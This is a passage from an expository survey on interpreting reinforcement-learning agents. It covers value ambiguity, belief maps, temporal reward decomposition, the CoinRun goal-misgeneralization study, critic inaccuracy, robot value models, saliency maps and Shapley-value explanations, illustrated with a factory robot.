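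### Two routes with the same value

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, argue that nobody can reliably recover an agent's expected future from its values after training. They prove this with a counterexample in which an agent makes two moves, each either up or down, and earns a reward only for the second, without discounting.

| First move | Second move | Return |
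|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | 2 |
| Up | Down | 1 |
| Down | Up | 1 |
| Down | Down | 2 |

Two routes each have a return of 2, so going up and going down from the start both have a Q-value of 2, and the starting state also has a value of 2. We can't tell from these numbers which route the agent will take. Yau and colleagues call this **value ambiguity**. By their theorem, it rules out this kind of post-hoc explanation whenever an environment has more than one best policy.

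The proof rules out post-hoc explanation only when best policies tie and people have nothing but the values. An engineer who also knew where each move leads and how the agent breaks ties could trace the route by hand. The shortcut shows that a single value can be ambiguous even without a tie, but there too the engineer lacks a fact that the value leaves out, the chance of a collision.

### What extra information can recover

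In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) work out when the missing facts can be recovered. Suppose a robot in a maze earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. The best value of a square $d$ steps from the goal depends only on $d$, so the Q-values show whether a move brings the robot closer, but not which of several equally distant squares it leads to. Rewards for other goals would distinguish those squares.

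Q-learning adjusts the values until they fit the environment, while Letcher and colleagues' P-learning uses fixed values, along with the policy and the rewards, and adjusts a model of the environment until the Bellman equation holds. If there are finitely many states and every action has one certain result, the values for a single goal are enough to recover the model for almost every reward function. Yau's chain is an exception, because its two middle states have the same value. If results are random, the general guarantee needs at least as many goals as there are states, or fewer if each action can lead to only a few states. Extra policies or discount factors can't generally make up for missing goals.

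These guarantees don't cover a factory robot with one reward function and unpredictable people around it. They also assume that the robot observes the full state. P-learning can still work when the guarantees don't apply. Letcher and colleagues trained an agent to move a simulated two-jointed arm to four fingertip positions. Its Q-values were poor, with a normalised error of 0.57, yet the recovered model's error was only 0.00012. Policies trained entirely inside that model did almost as well as possible on three new goals, including a target joint speed. An engineer could run the robot's own policy inside such a model to see what its Q-values imply will happen. *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions* (2025) had earlier tried inverting the Bellman equation too, but Letcher and colleagues say it relies on an assumption that rarely holds in practice.

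A policy can even reveal a model of its environment without any values, if it is good at enough tasks. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can pursue any sequence of up to $n$ subgoals, and that succeeds at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent. From its choices, they can estimate the probability $P$ that an action leads to a given state, with an error of at most

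$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If the chance that a worker steps out is 10%, with $n = 21$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the maximum error is 10 percentage points, so the estimate could be anything from 0 to 20%. A robot that only collects and delivers parts is much less general than this example assumes, and its policy would reveal less.

Engineers can also test a value function without reconstructing anything. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) used PPO to train an agent to play Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. They edited single features of saved game states and observed how the critic's value estimate changed. A player needs an iron pickaxe to collect a diamond. In 95.61% of cases, the critic gave the state with both a diamond and the pickaxe a higher value than any state lacking one or both, so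 it had learned more than an association between diamonds and rewards. The same pattern held for iron and a stone pickaxe in 87.67% of cases.

The same study shows that a value doesn't identify which gains or losses the critic expects. The agent ended 69% of its games by walking into lava, and in 72% of those cases the critic's estimate just beforehand was negative, so it predicted more losses than gains. To find out which losses, the researchers had to look at the game itself. The agent had almost always nearly run out of food, water or energy. Running out would have reduced its health and therefore its reward, while walking into lava ended the game without a penalty. Adding a penalty of 2 for dying stopped the behaviour. For the factory robot, an engineer could add a person to the LiDAR scan and see whether the value falls, but a fall might mean that the critic expects a collision or just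 a delay.

The theorem also doesn't cover what happens inside a network. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and has plans in its internal activity. The researchers could read these plans, and altering them changed what the agent did.

### What will happen and what the robot expects

The obvious way to predict what a robot will do next is to copy the current situation into a simulator and run the policy. This works for any policy network, but the simulator has to be accurate. Each run shows only one possible future, so an unpredictable environment needs many runs. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that randomness and errors from training can make these forecasts imprecise.

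Even a perfect simulation might not show why the robot chose its action. Suppose people stepped into the aisle half the time in the training simulator but almost never do in the factory. An accurate simulation of the factory would show a clear aisle, and the robot's long detour would look pointless, because the robot is avoiding collisions it learned to expect in training. To fix the detour, an engineer needs to know about that mistaken expectation. The accurate forecast is still what a worker needs when deciding whether it is safe to walk past.

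### Belief maps

Yau and colleagues recover the expectation by recording it during training. Alongside each Q-value, the agent learns a **belief map**, $\mathbf{H}(s,a)$. This is a table of how often the agent expects to visit every state and take every action there, with later visits counting for less. After each step, the agent updates the map in the same way as the Q-value:

$$\mathbf{H}(s,a) \leftarrow \mathbf{H}(s,a) + \eta\left(\mathbf{1}_{s,a} + \gamma\,\mathbf{H}(s',a^*) - \mathbf{H}(s,a)\right), \qquad a^* = \arg\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

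Here $\mathbf{1}_{s,a}$ is a table with a 1 for the current state and action and 0 everywhere else. It replaces the reward in the Q-learning update, so the belief map adds up discounted visits the way Q-learning adds up discounted rewards.

The map and the Q-value are **consistent** if multiplying each expected visit by its reward, then adding up the results, gives the Q-value:

$$\sum_{x,u} \mathbf{H}(s,a)[x,u]\;R(x,u) = Q(s,a)$$

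In the aisle example, with a discount of 0.95, only two entries in each map carry a reward:

| Action | Goal visits | Collision visits | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.812 | 0.095 | 20 × 0.812 − 20 × 0.095 = 14.3 |
| Round | 0.815 | 0 | 20 × 0.815 = 16.3 |

The other entries don't affect the total, but they show the route the robot expects to take. In Yau's chain, the map for up would contain the upper state and the map for down would contain the lower one, so the maps would distinguish two actions that both have a value of 2.

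If the maps and the Q-values all start at zero, they start out consistent, because zero visits earn zero reward. Each update uses the same step, next action and learning rate for both, so they stay consistent throughout training, even while the Q-values are badly wrong. A map that starts with random numbers has no such guarantee, although it eventually converges to the correct visit counts. Consistency also requires the reward to depend only on the state and action. In blackjack, where the result depends on the dealer's hidden card, Yau and colleagues had to add separate states for going bust, winning, drawing and losing.

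A blackjack example shows what a mistaken expectation looks like. One agent was trained properly and another on a small, fixed store of past hands. Both were then given a hand worth 7 points, with the dealer showing a 5. No single card can take a hand from 7 past 21, so drawing another is safe. But the second agent's belief map gave too much weight to eventually going bust, and the agent tended to stop drawing too early. A simulation with newly dealt cards would show how often the agent actually goes bust, but not the inflated risk it had learned from its old hands.

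In Dietterich's taxi problem, the maps for the best and second-best actions showed two equally good routes, which is a case of value ambiguity. In cart-pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the map was much more spread out than the path the cart took. The cart's physics is predictable, but the agent sees only rough categories of position and speed, so it can't tell exactly where it is starting from.

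The method suits these small tasks because it needs large maps. Each of the taxi problem's 3,000 Q-values needs a map with 3,000 entries, or 9 million in all. A neural network can estimate the maps instead, but its weights start at random, so consistency is no longer guaranteed. When Yau and colleagues used networks for the taxi problem, the maps became noticeably fuzzier but still showed similar intentions. Yau and colleagues warn that a wrong map could lead engineers to make a harmful repair or investigators to hold the wrong party responsible for an accident.

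They suggest making the maps smaller by counting visits to concepts people recognise, rather than to every state. A factory robot's map might count moments spent close to a worker, in the main aisle or at a machine. This map would be readable, but it could reproduce the Q-value only if those concepts determined the whole reward.

### Predicting outcomes step by step

Discounting hides timing in a belief map too. A one-in-five chance of a collision about 15 steps away would give nearly the same value as the 0.095 visits from the one-in-ten chance on the second step. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* presents TPD, a method that predicts the outcome at each future step separately. For an event such as a collision, it predicts the probability of the event at each step.

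TPD learns these predictions through **fixed-horizon temporal-difference learning**. Let $Q_h(s,a)$ be the total outcome expected over the next $h$ steps, with $Q_0 = 0$. If $o$ is the outcome of the current step and $a'$ is the action the policy would take next, the update is

$$Q_h(s,a) \leftarrow Q_h(s,a) + \eta\left(o + \gamma\,Q_{h-1}(s',a') - Q_h(s,a)\right)$$

The robot learns its one-step prediction directly from what happened, its two-step prediction from the one-step prediction, and so on. Without discounting, subtracting each prediction from the next longer one gives the expected outcome at each step. If the robot expects no collisions within one step, 0.1 within two and 0.1 within three, all of the risk is at the second step. Predictions stored in a table provably converge under the same conditions as drQ's component values.

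One test of TPD used a simulated taxi that can run out of fuel. Each move uses one unit, even when traffic holds the taxi in place, which happens one time in ten. With 10 units, the taxi would most likely pick up its passenger after four or five steps and finish after nine or ten. With 9 units, it would probably refuel first and pick up the passenger from about step 18. A pair of Q-values would not have revealed this change of plan.

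In another situation, the taxi's preferred move was south. The predictions showed a quick pickup and drop-off, but also about a 50% chance of running out of fuel at step 6. Going east meant refuelling first and travelling for longer, with a comparable risk of running out later. An engineer could reasonably respond by raising the penalty for an empty tank.

TPD needs a lot of extra training. The researchers trained the taxi's policy for 500,000 steps, then trained a separate predictor for each of six events, using 5 million steps each and looking 30 steps ahead. Compared with exact probabilities, the predictions had mean squared errors below 0.001 for every event. The largest errors were serious, although the researchers call the explanations reliable. Depending on the event, the worst error was 0.12 to 0.28 for actions the policy chose and 0.21 to 0.78 for actions it rejected. The predictions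 start at zero, and most of the errors were underestimates. Underestimates are the more dangerous kind of error for a robot near people, because a collision risk would tend to look smaller than it is.

Unlike a belief map, TPD predicts what will happen, not what the agent expects, because its predictors learn from actual outcomes after the policy is fixed. Applied to the badly trained blackjack agent, it would learn the true risk of going bust and miss the agent's mistaken expectation. But TPD doesn't need the agent's values, so in principle it could forecast the results of a PPO robot's policy network. The paper tests it only on the taxi and leaves continuous problems for later work.

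### Agents that output their next rewards

Temporal reward decomposition (TRD) builds the timeline into the agent's own values. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, illustrate it with a drone that can fly down to collect four coins worth 1 each, or up to a chest worth 4. With a discount of 0.95, the two Q-values are close, but the rewards behind them arrive very differently:

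| Direction | Now | +1 step | +2 steps | +3 steps | +4 steps | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |

The undiscounted rewards are equal, so the drone prefers down only because the coins arrive sooner. An ordinary agent's network outputs only the last column. A TRD agent's network outputs the expected reward for each of the next $N$ steps, plus one number for everything later. These add up to the Q-value by the same rule as reward components. The agent has to learn the parts because the total doesn't determine them.

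Towers and colleagues give each output its own training target, because many sets of outputs have the same sum and training only the total wouldn't determine them. The first output should match the reward the agent has just received. The second should match the discounted first output from the next state, the third should match the discounted second, and so on. The agent still adds up the outputs to choose its action, so the timeline shows the numbers that determine the choice, including any mistakes in them.

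They didn't train these agents from nothing. They started with existing agents for three Atari games and trained new ones to imitate them, first on 1 million stored steps and then in the games themselves. With 25 separate future rewards, the new agents scored slightly higher than the originals:

| Game | Original agent | TRD agent |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 386.9 | 399.0 |
| Space Invaders | 1,324 | 1,444 |
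| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,433 | 2,756 |

Training ran about 10% slower, at 248 steps per second instead of 274. Towers (2025), in *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making*, reports that the new agents needed about 4 million frames of play, a tenth of what the originals needed. An engineer could replace the old agent with the new one, or keep the old agent and use the new one to explain it. In the second case, as with any copy, the explanations may not fit the old agent exactly, because the two agents' Q-values were close but not identical.

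Towers and colleagues used example agents that predict 40 steps ahead. In Space Invaders, one agent expected a reward every eight or nine steps, which matches how often it can shoot. In Seaquest, the agent expected an early reward if it fired, a slightly later one if it did nothing, and almost the same rewards after that, apparently because it expected to fire a moment later anyway. If the factory robot's choice between passing a worker and waiting showed the same pattern, an engineer would know that waiting caused only a short delay.

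At 50 actions a second, forty steps cover only 0.8 seconds, so a +20 for reaching the goal would usually fall into the final output with all the other later rewards. Towers acknowledges this weakness for rare rewards. Each output can instead cover several steps, so 40 groups of 25 steps would extend the timeline to 20 seconds. But the Atari tests used groups of at most six, and the new agents' Q-values matched the originals best with no grouping. The timelines are also hard to read without training. When a language model summarised them for 100 people, 34.9% of their guesses at an agent's goal were right, against 25% by chance.

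TRD has a version for state values, which would suit the critics that PPO uses. An engineer could use it to see that the critic predicts a penalty in about two seconds, but not whether slowing down would avoid it, because the critic doesn't estimate a separate value for each action.

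## When the critic does not describe the policy network

Timelines, belief maps and reward components make value estimates easier to read. But in a PPO or SAC robot, the policy network chooses actions without using those estimates, so an explanation based on the critic can be wrong about the robot's behaviour even when the critic is easy to read. For example, if the critic predicts a collision on the straight route, an engineer might tell the worker that the robot went round to avoid one, when the policy network has only learned to keep left in that aisle.

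### The agent that ran through a wall

The clearest example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on the game with PPO in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). In all 100,000 training levels, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall, and reaching it ended the level.

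When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still ran skilfully to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin. This is **goal misgeneralization**: in a new environment, an agent still acts capably but earns little reward, because it appears to pursue a different objective from the one it trained on. An agent that gets stuck or wanders about has a different problem, a failure of capability. To separate the two, Langosco and colleagues ask whether the agent's route $\tau$ is more probable under a mixture of agents that pursue goals than under a mixture of arbitrary policies:

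$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

They tried this on artificial routes in a grid. The estimated probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999 for routes that headed for the goal's old position and 0.07 for routes that wandered at random after the starting point changed.

The CoinRun reward was correct, but an engineer who read it would have wrongly expected the agent to fetch the coin. Reading the critic might seem safer because it shows what the agent learned. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

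So far, the end of the level seemed to be the goal for both the critic and the policy. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. In a typical run, the critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just in front of the wall, so an agent that followed the critic would have stopped there, or come back after passing through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time.

By the critic's own estimates, going through the wall would be a mistake. Suppose the critic estimates a value of 9 in front of the wall and 5 behind it. Going through earns no reward, so with the experiment's discount of 0.999, the advantage of that step is $0.999 \times 5 - 9 \approx -4$. PPO would have made the step less probable during training, but the agent never trained there.

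Langosco and colleagues conclude that the policy had learned to move right while the critic had learned to value the wall. This is plausible because moving right was a good choice from any position in training, whereas predicting the return required some sign of how close the reward was. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that a policy needs features that help it choose actions, while a critic needs features that help it predict returns. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that the two specialise in different information when they are separate networks. In CoinRun, the policy and critic learned different things even though they shared the layers that process the image.

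The implications for robots are less clear. Neither network was trained on walls that let the agent through, and the agent could not learn to stop because the level always ended at the coin. On the training levels, moving right and moving to the wall were the same, so an explanation based on the critic would have predicted the agent's path well. The experiment shows that a policy can depart from its critic outside its training conditions, but not that robots often do this. The experiment also used a critic that estimates $V$, whereas a SAC critic rates actions directly. SAC trains the policy network on those ratings, which might keep the policy closer to the critic.

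However, robots meet things that were missing from their training. For example, a factory might hang a plastic strip curtain across a doorway, and the curtain would look solid to a LiDAR even though a robot could drive through it. More varied training reduces the danger: when just 2% of the CoinRun training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent went for the coin far more often. But the designers have to know which feature to vary, and the need to vary the coin's position is obvious only in hindsight.

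### How far critics miss the actual returns

Critics can also be inaccurate in familiar conditions. In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) trained simulated robots with PPO and a related method, TRPO. On Walker2d, a two-legged walker, the value networks predicted their training targets well, even for data they had not trained on. But on the same data, they missed the actual returns by about 50%.

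This is possible because the training target is not the actual return. The network learns to match

$$V_{\text{old}}(s) + \hat A(s)$$

which is its own previous estimate plus a correction from recent experience. It can match this number closely while the number itself is far from the truth.

Such a poor critic was still very useful, since agents trained without one earned almost ten times less reward. To see how an inaccurate critic can help, suppose that swerving brings a return of 12 and braking a return of 8. A critic that correctly estimates 10 for the situation gives advantages of +2 and −2, while one that estimates 5 gives +7 and +3. The gap between the two actions is 4 in both cases. In theory, if the returns are complete, the two critics have the same average effect on the policy and differ only in how noisy the updates are. Training can therefore tolerate the error, but an engineer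 who used the 5 to explain the robot's expected return would understate it by half.

Some of the error in SAC comes from its design, because the two critics learn from the lower of their estimates. *Stein Variational Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) froze policies after a million steps of training on simulated tasks and compared the critics' estimates with the returns the policies earned. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, SAC's estimates were 55 points too low on average. Another critic predicted a range of returns, and the range that should have contained 80% of the returns contained 1%. With the average error removed, it contained 92%, which suggests that the range had a reasonable width but was in the wrong place.

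Roditis, Filntisis and Maragos (2026), in *A Geometric Approach to Soft Actor-Critic with Zonotopes for Locomotion Learning*, go further by subtracting an extra margin from each critic's estimate. Their critics almost never overestimated, and their simulated robots earned the highest average return on two of four walking tasks. Such critics are designed for caution more than accuracy, which is sensible for training but a problem for anyone who reads their values as forecasts.

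An engineer can't always correct a critic's estimates by adding points, because critics sometimes overestimate returns. *Hybrid TD3* (2026) measured critics on four robot-arm tasks and found that a version of SAC strongly overestimated its returns when training conditions varied widely. The paper attributes part of the measured error to the policy network's own difficulty in learning the task.

A bias in the critic might not matter much for explanation if it is the same for each action. If the critic rates both going round and waiting 55 points too low, the difference between them is still right. But an average error doesn't show whether the bias is the same for both actions. To find out, someone would have to measure the error separately for the action the robot took and the one it rejected.

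### Value models for robots that follow instructions

Some vision-language-action (VLA) robots now learn with the help of a value model, usually a large network that takes video of the task as input. In one common recipe, designers use the value model to label each action in recorded attempts as better or worse than expected. The policy then learns to produce actions with this label as an extra input. *GigaBrain-0.5M* (2026) reports that the label stays fixed at "better" when the robot is deployed, and that operators can switch off the model that predicts values. The values shape the policy during training, but they aren't used to compare the robot's possible actions during deployment.

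On about a million frames of video from eight tasks, the best value model in that study had an average error of 0.062 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its rank correlation of 0.80 means it put roughly nine in ten pairs of moments in the right order. This may overstate how well the model judges progress, because a model can order most moments correctly just by tracking time. A shirt, for example, is usually more folded after three minutes than after one. *Robo-ValueRL* (2026) criticizes existing measures for mainly assessing attempts in which everything goes well.

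Lv, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ViVa*, looked at the moments when something goes wrong. They took 50 new attempts at each of three real two-armed tasks, marked the errors by hand, and checked whether the value fell after each one. These are the results for a value model built like the one behind $\pi^*_{0.6}$, a VLA model trained with this recipe:

| Task | Overall correlation | Errors followed by a fall in value |
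|---|---|---|
| Folding a shirt | 0.74 | 50% |
| Packing a box | 0.95 | 51% |
| Tidying a paper roll | 0.93 | 67% |

A model whose estimates moved up or down at random would catch about half of the errors, so on two of the tasks this one did no better than chance. The model that Lv and colleagues propose also predicts the robot's future joint positions, and it caught 100%, 61% and 78% of the errors. The shirt result may be unreliable, because the detection rates they give for that task are all 0%, 50% or 100%, which suggests there were very few errors to catch. Robots trained with the better value model succeeded more often, averaging 80% against 63%.

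In *RoboValue*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested a much wider range of models on 2,792 recorded attempts at 35 simulated and real tasks. In one test, they played a successful attempt forwards and then backwards, so the value should rise and then fall. A model whose value always rises would score 0 out of 100. TOPReward-32B scored 94 on ordinary forward video but 25 on this test. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 99 and 96, so not every model has this problem. Recovery from errors was harder for all the models. The researchers checked whether values fell after an error, rose during an attempt to fix it, and then rose or fell depending on whether the fix worked. No model got more than 39% of these sequences right.

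The researchers also changed the instruction but kept the same video. For every version of a model called Robo-Dopamine, more than half of the changes to the object, action, placement or constraints had no effect on how much the value rose. If a robot relied on such a model to explain why it was moving the red cup, the model might give the same values for an instruction to move the blue one.

These models judge progress from video. Most of them don't estimate the return of a particular policy, so their scores don't measure how often a critic disagrees with the policy it trained. The scores do show that a value estimate can track progress well over a whole task and still be wrong at the moment a worker would ask about.

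### What a label leaves unexplained

Splitting the critic by type of reward, as SAC-D does, doesn't remove this problem, because each component's value is still the output of a neural network. The label "collision" identifies the rewards that the output was trained to predict, but not the features of the LiDAR scan that the prediction depends on.

The coin is the only source of reward in CoinRun, so the decomposition has just one component, which a designer could reasonably have labelled "coin". But the critic's output ignored the coin and responded to the end of the level. Similarly, if simulated workers mostly stepped out in narrow aisles, a factory robot's collision value might depend on how narrow the aisle is. The collision bar on the engineer's chart would then be short in a wide loading bay, even with someone standing in front of the robot.

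Inspecting the critic does not easily show whether it values the coin. Langosco and colleagues calculated how strongly each pixel affected the critic's value estimate. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, but the direction of the effects was hard to interpret, and dangerous buzzsaws sometimes appeared to raise the value. From these calculations alone, they could not rule out that the coin mattered somewhat. Comparing images with and without a coin gave a much clearer result, but they knew to make that comparison only because they already suspected the coin.

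### Closing the gap

One remedy is to choose actions by their values, as a Q-learning robot does. SeeQ also does this, but only among the actions its policy proposes.

The robot has to wait for the values, however. The models that Lv and colleagues timed took between 0.11 and 0.32 seconds per frame, and a robot that acts 50 times a second has 0.02 seconds for each action. A small critic would be much faster. Choosing the highest value also favours actions that the critic has overrated. Suppose ten actions are equally good, and the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. The chosen action will be overrated by about 3 on average. The explanation would be faithful, since the inflated value did determine the choice, but it would overstate how well the robot will perform.

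The values may not improve the robot's choices either. *V-VLAPS* (Ren, Salamatian and colleagues, 2026) added a value estimate to a system that searches through a VLA model's possible actions before moving. At the normal search budget, it did about as well across five sets of tasks as the same search without values. In many of the hard failures, the search ran out of time at the first decision, where the predicted values were close together. An explanation that the robot rated one grip at 0.52 and another at 0.51 would be true, but people would learn little from it.

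Designers who want to keep the policy network in charge could check it against the critic while the robot runs. With a critic that estimates Q-values, the robot can compare its chosen action with a sample of alternatives, $A_s$:

$$g(s) = \max_{a \in A_s} Q(s,a) - Q(s,\pi(s))$$

If the policy network drives straight at the worker when going round has the higher value, $g$ is $16.3 - 14.3 = 2$. When $g$ exceeds some threshold, the robot could slow down, or at least withhold an explanation that the critic doesn't support. Engineers can't make this comparison with a PPO critic, but they could still watch for unexpected falls in its estimate. Doing so would have revealed the disagreement at the permeable wall.

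The threshold is hard to set. A check that runs 50 times a second and gives a false alarm one time in a thousand would interrupt the robot three times a minute. The critic may also need information that only the simulator has, such as the height maps in FlashSAC. More seriously, the critic and the policy network learned from the same experience and can share mistakes. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin but left the wall solid, the critic assigned high value to the end of the level and the agent ran there, so the check would have found nothing wrong.

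Engineers can catch a shared mistake by comparing the critic's predictions with the rewards the robot actually collects. They run the finished policy on trips that the critic didn't train on and add up the discounted rewards from each. Marchesini and Amato (2023), in *Improving Deep Policy Gradients with Value Function Search*, made this comparison with 1,000 complete episodes after every 100,000 steps of training. They were testing a method that makes altered copies of the critic and keeps whichever best fits recent experience. The method lowered the critic's error, and PPO's returns rose by 26% on average over five simulated tasks.

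A thousand episodes take little time in a simulator, but on a real robot, a thousand one-minute trips take nearly 17 hours, and the engineers have to repeat them whenever they retrain the policy. If one trip in a thousand ends in a collision, there is a 37% chance of seeing none in those trips, which would leave the collision component almost untested. The trips also provide no data on actions the robot didn't take. To check the value of driving straight at the worker, the engineers would have to make the robot do it, either in a simulator or with a dummy in place of the worker.

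With an accurate critic, the engineer could truthfully tell the worker that going round was the better choice. But the policy network might have gone round because it always keeps left in that aisle, and measuring the critic cannot rule this out.

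## What can be read from the policy network itself

To find out whether the factory robot was avoiding the worker or just keeping left, an engineer has to examine the network that steered it. The simplest methods measure how the network's output depends on each input, without looking at its internal activity. Others look for the internal activity that produces an action.

### Heat maps of the input

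A **saliency map** is a heat map showing which parts of an input most affect a network's output. Michaud and colleagues made saliency maps for their Atari reward models by blurring each patch of an image in turn and recording how much the output changed. Other methods cover a whole object at a time, or calculate each pixel's effect from the network's weights. For a LiDAR robot, an engineer could slightly shorten each range reading in turn and map the change in the robot's velocity command.

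Even if the map is brightest at the beams that hit the worker, this does not establish that the robot recognised a person. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, looked at how often researchers test such conclusions. They found 46 claims about game-playing agents in 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Forty offered an explanation of what the agent had learned or why it acted as it did, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Some were impossible to test, such as a claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

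Atrey and colleagues tested three explanations on agents trained with an actor-critic method to play two Atari games. They changed the game itself instead of blurring the picture, so the agent saw only images that the game could produce.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball to knock bricks out of a wall. A popular claim is that agents learn to aim at a tunnel through the wall, and the saliency map was bright around the tunnel. Researchers tested this claim by shifting the bricks, which moved the tunnel too. If the agent was looking for tunnels, the bright area should have moved with the tunnel. It faded when the bricks moved left and brightened when they moved right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern.

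In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the map was often as bright over the displayed score as over the player. When the researchers reset the score, randomised it, froze it or made it count down, the agent earned less, usually because it died early. The score therefore did matter, as the map suggested. But the map stayed about equally bright over the score under every change, even though some changes harmed the agent's play much more than others. The last explanation was that the agent watched for nearby enemies, but moving an enemy closer or further away had almost no effect on how bright the map was over that enemy.

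Three explanations in two games are too few to show how many of the 46 claims are false, but they show that a convincing interpretation of a map can fail when tested. Atrey and colleagues recommend using the maps to find hypotheses rather than to confirm them. Part of the problem is that a blurred patch never occurs in the game, so the network's response to it may have little to do with how the agent normally plays. Shortening a single LiDAR beam would be similarly artificial, because a real person blocks several beams at once.

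### Dividing the credit among inputs

Changing one input at a time can also miss inputs that duplicate each other. If either of two beams is enough to reveal the worker, changing only one has no effect, so both look unimportant on the map. **Shapley values** avoid this by considering every combination of inputs. They come from game theory, where they divide a result fairly among the players who produced it. Suppose three parties hold 49, 49 and 2 seats in a parliament, and a vote needs a majority. Any two parties can pass it, so each has a Shapley value of one third, despite the difference in seats.

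For a network with $n$ inputs, let $v(C)$ be its output when only the inputs in the set $C$ are known. The Shapley value of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \,\subseteq\, F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\left[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\right]$$

where $F$ is the set of all inputs. In words, reveal the inputs one at a time, note how much the output changes when input $i$ appears, and average over every possible order. The values always add up to the difference between knowing all the inputs and knowing none.

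Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, apply Shapley values to reinforcement learning in a method called SVERL. The method can divide up the probability of an action, the return the agent actually earns, or a prediction of that return. They call these behaviour, outcomes and predictions, although "behaviour" here means the choice of a single action, not a recurring pattern.

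In their example, a self-driving car follows signs at two junctions, each giving the direction and distance of the destination. At the first junction, the sign points right and shows 10 miles, but turning left would be just as quick. At the second, the sign points left and shows 2 miles, and turning right would take the car off the map and end the trip. The car receives a reward of −1 for each turn and 10 for arriving.

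SVERL calculates Shapley values from what the car would do with parts of the sign hidden. To work this out, it averages the car's behavior over the situations the car actually encounters that match what is still visible. Either half of the sign identifies the junction. With the whole sign hidden, the car could be at either junction, so it turns left half the time.

| Junction | Quantity | Whole sign | Direction only | Distance only | Nothing | Shapley value of each input |
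|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Probability of turning right | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| First | Actual return | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| First | Predicted return | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8.5 | −0.25 |
| Second | Probability of turning left | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Second | Actual return | 9 | 9 | 9 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Second | Predicted return | 9 | 9 | 9 | 8.5 | 0.25 |

At the second junction, revealing the direction first raises the actual return from 4 to 9, a gain of 5. Revealing it after the distance adds nothing, so the direction's average gain is 2.5. The distance's average gain is also 2.5.

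The three quantities can be quite different. At the first junction, the sign determines which way the car turns but has no effect on its return, because the two routes are equally good. The sign lowers the predicted return because it shows that the car still has two turns to make.

Beechey and colleagues point out that several earlier studies calculated Shapley values for an agent's value function, which explains only the agent's predictions of return. In noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent, a perfect player always draws. The predicted return is therefore zero in every position, and no square gets any credit, even when the player has to block a winning line. Dividing the actual return among the squares instead gives most of the credit to the opponent's two marks in that line. Someone could easily make the same mistake with a PPO robot by concluding that a person caused the swerve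 because that person strongly affects the critic's prediction.

Even SVERL's values for an action don't show which input the network used. If the car's network read only the direction, the table would be the same, because in the car's experience each distance always appears with the same direction. Similarly, suppose the factory robot meets people only in narrow aisles, and every narrow aisle has someone in it. "Person" and "narrow aisle" then get equal credit when the robot goes round the person, whether the network responds to the person or just keeps left in narrow aisles.

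An alternative is to fill in the hidden inputs independently of the visible ones, which would pair a narrow aisle with no person. If half the robot's situations are narrow aisles and its network keeps left in them whether or not a person is there, the aisle now gets a value of 0.5 and the person gets 0. Beechey and colleagues mostly avoid this approach because it can create impossible situations, in which the network's output means little. But an empty narrow aisle is possible, and it is the case the engineer most needs to check.

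Shapley values also take a lot of computation. Thirty inputs have more than a billion combinations, and each combination needs an average over many states. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) trains neural networks to predict the values instead. In a small code-breaking game with 8 inputs and 53 states, the mean squared error of the predictions fell below 0.01. Training also converged reliably in versions with up to 36 inputs and at least 280 billion states, but the accuracy there is unknown because nobody can calculate the exact values for comparison. Beechey and Şimşek have not yet tried the method on real-world systems or with users.

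SVERL's theory covers continuous actions, so an engineer could in principle divide the factory robot's velocity command among the policy's inputs. Each result would apply to a single moment. Averaging the results over a whole shift would be useless, because they measure departures from the robot's average action. These departures cancel out, so each input's average contribution is exactly zero.

Beechey and colleagues warn that the values do not reveal "causal mechanisms or the internal reasoning" behind a choice, and that people tend to read too much into them. As an example, they cite their own 2023 paper on a simulated taxi, in which they accidentally swapped the values of the taxi's two coordinates and published an interpretation of the swapped numbers.

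### Features inside robot models

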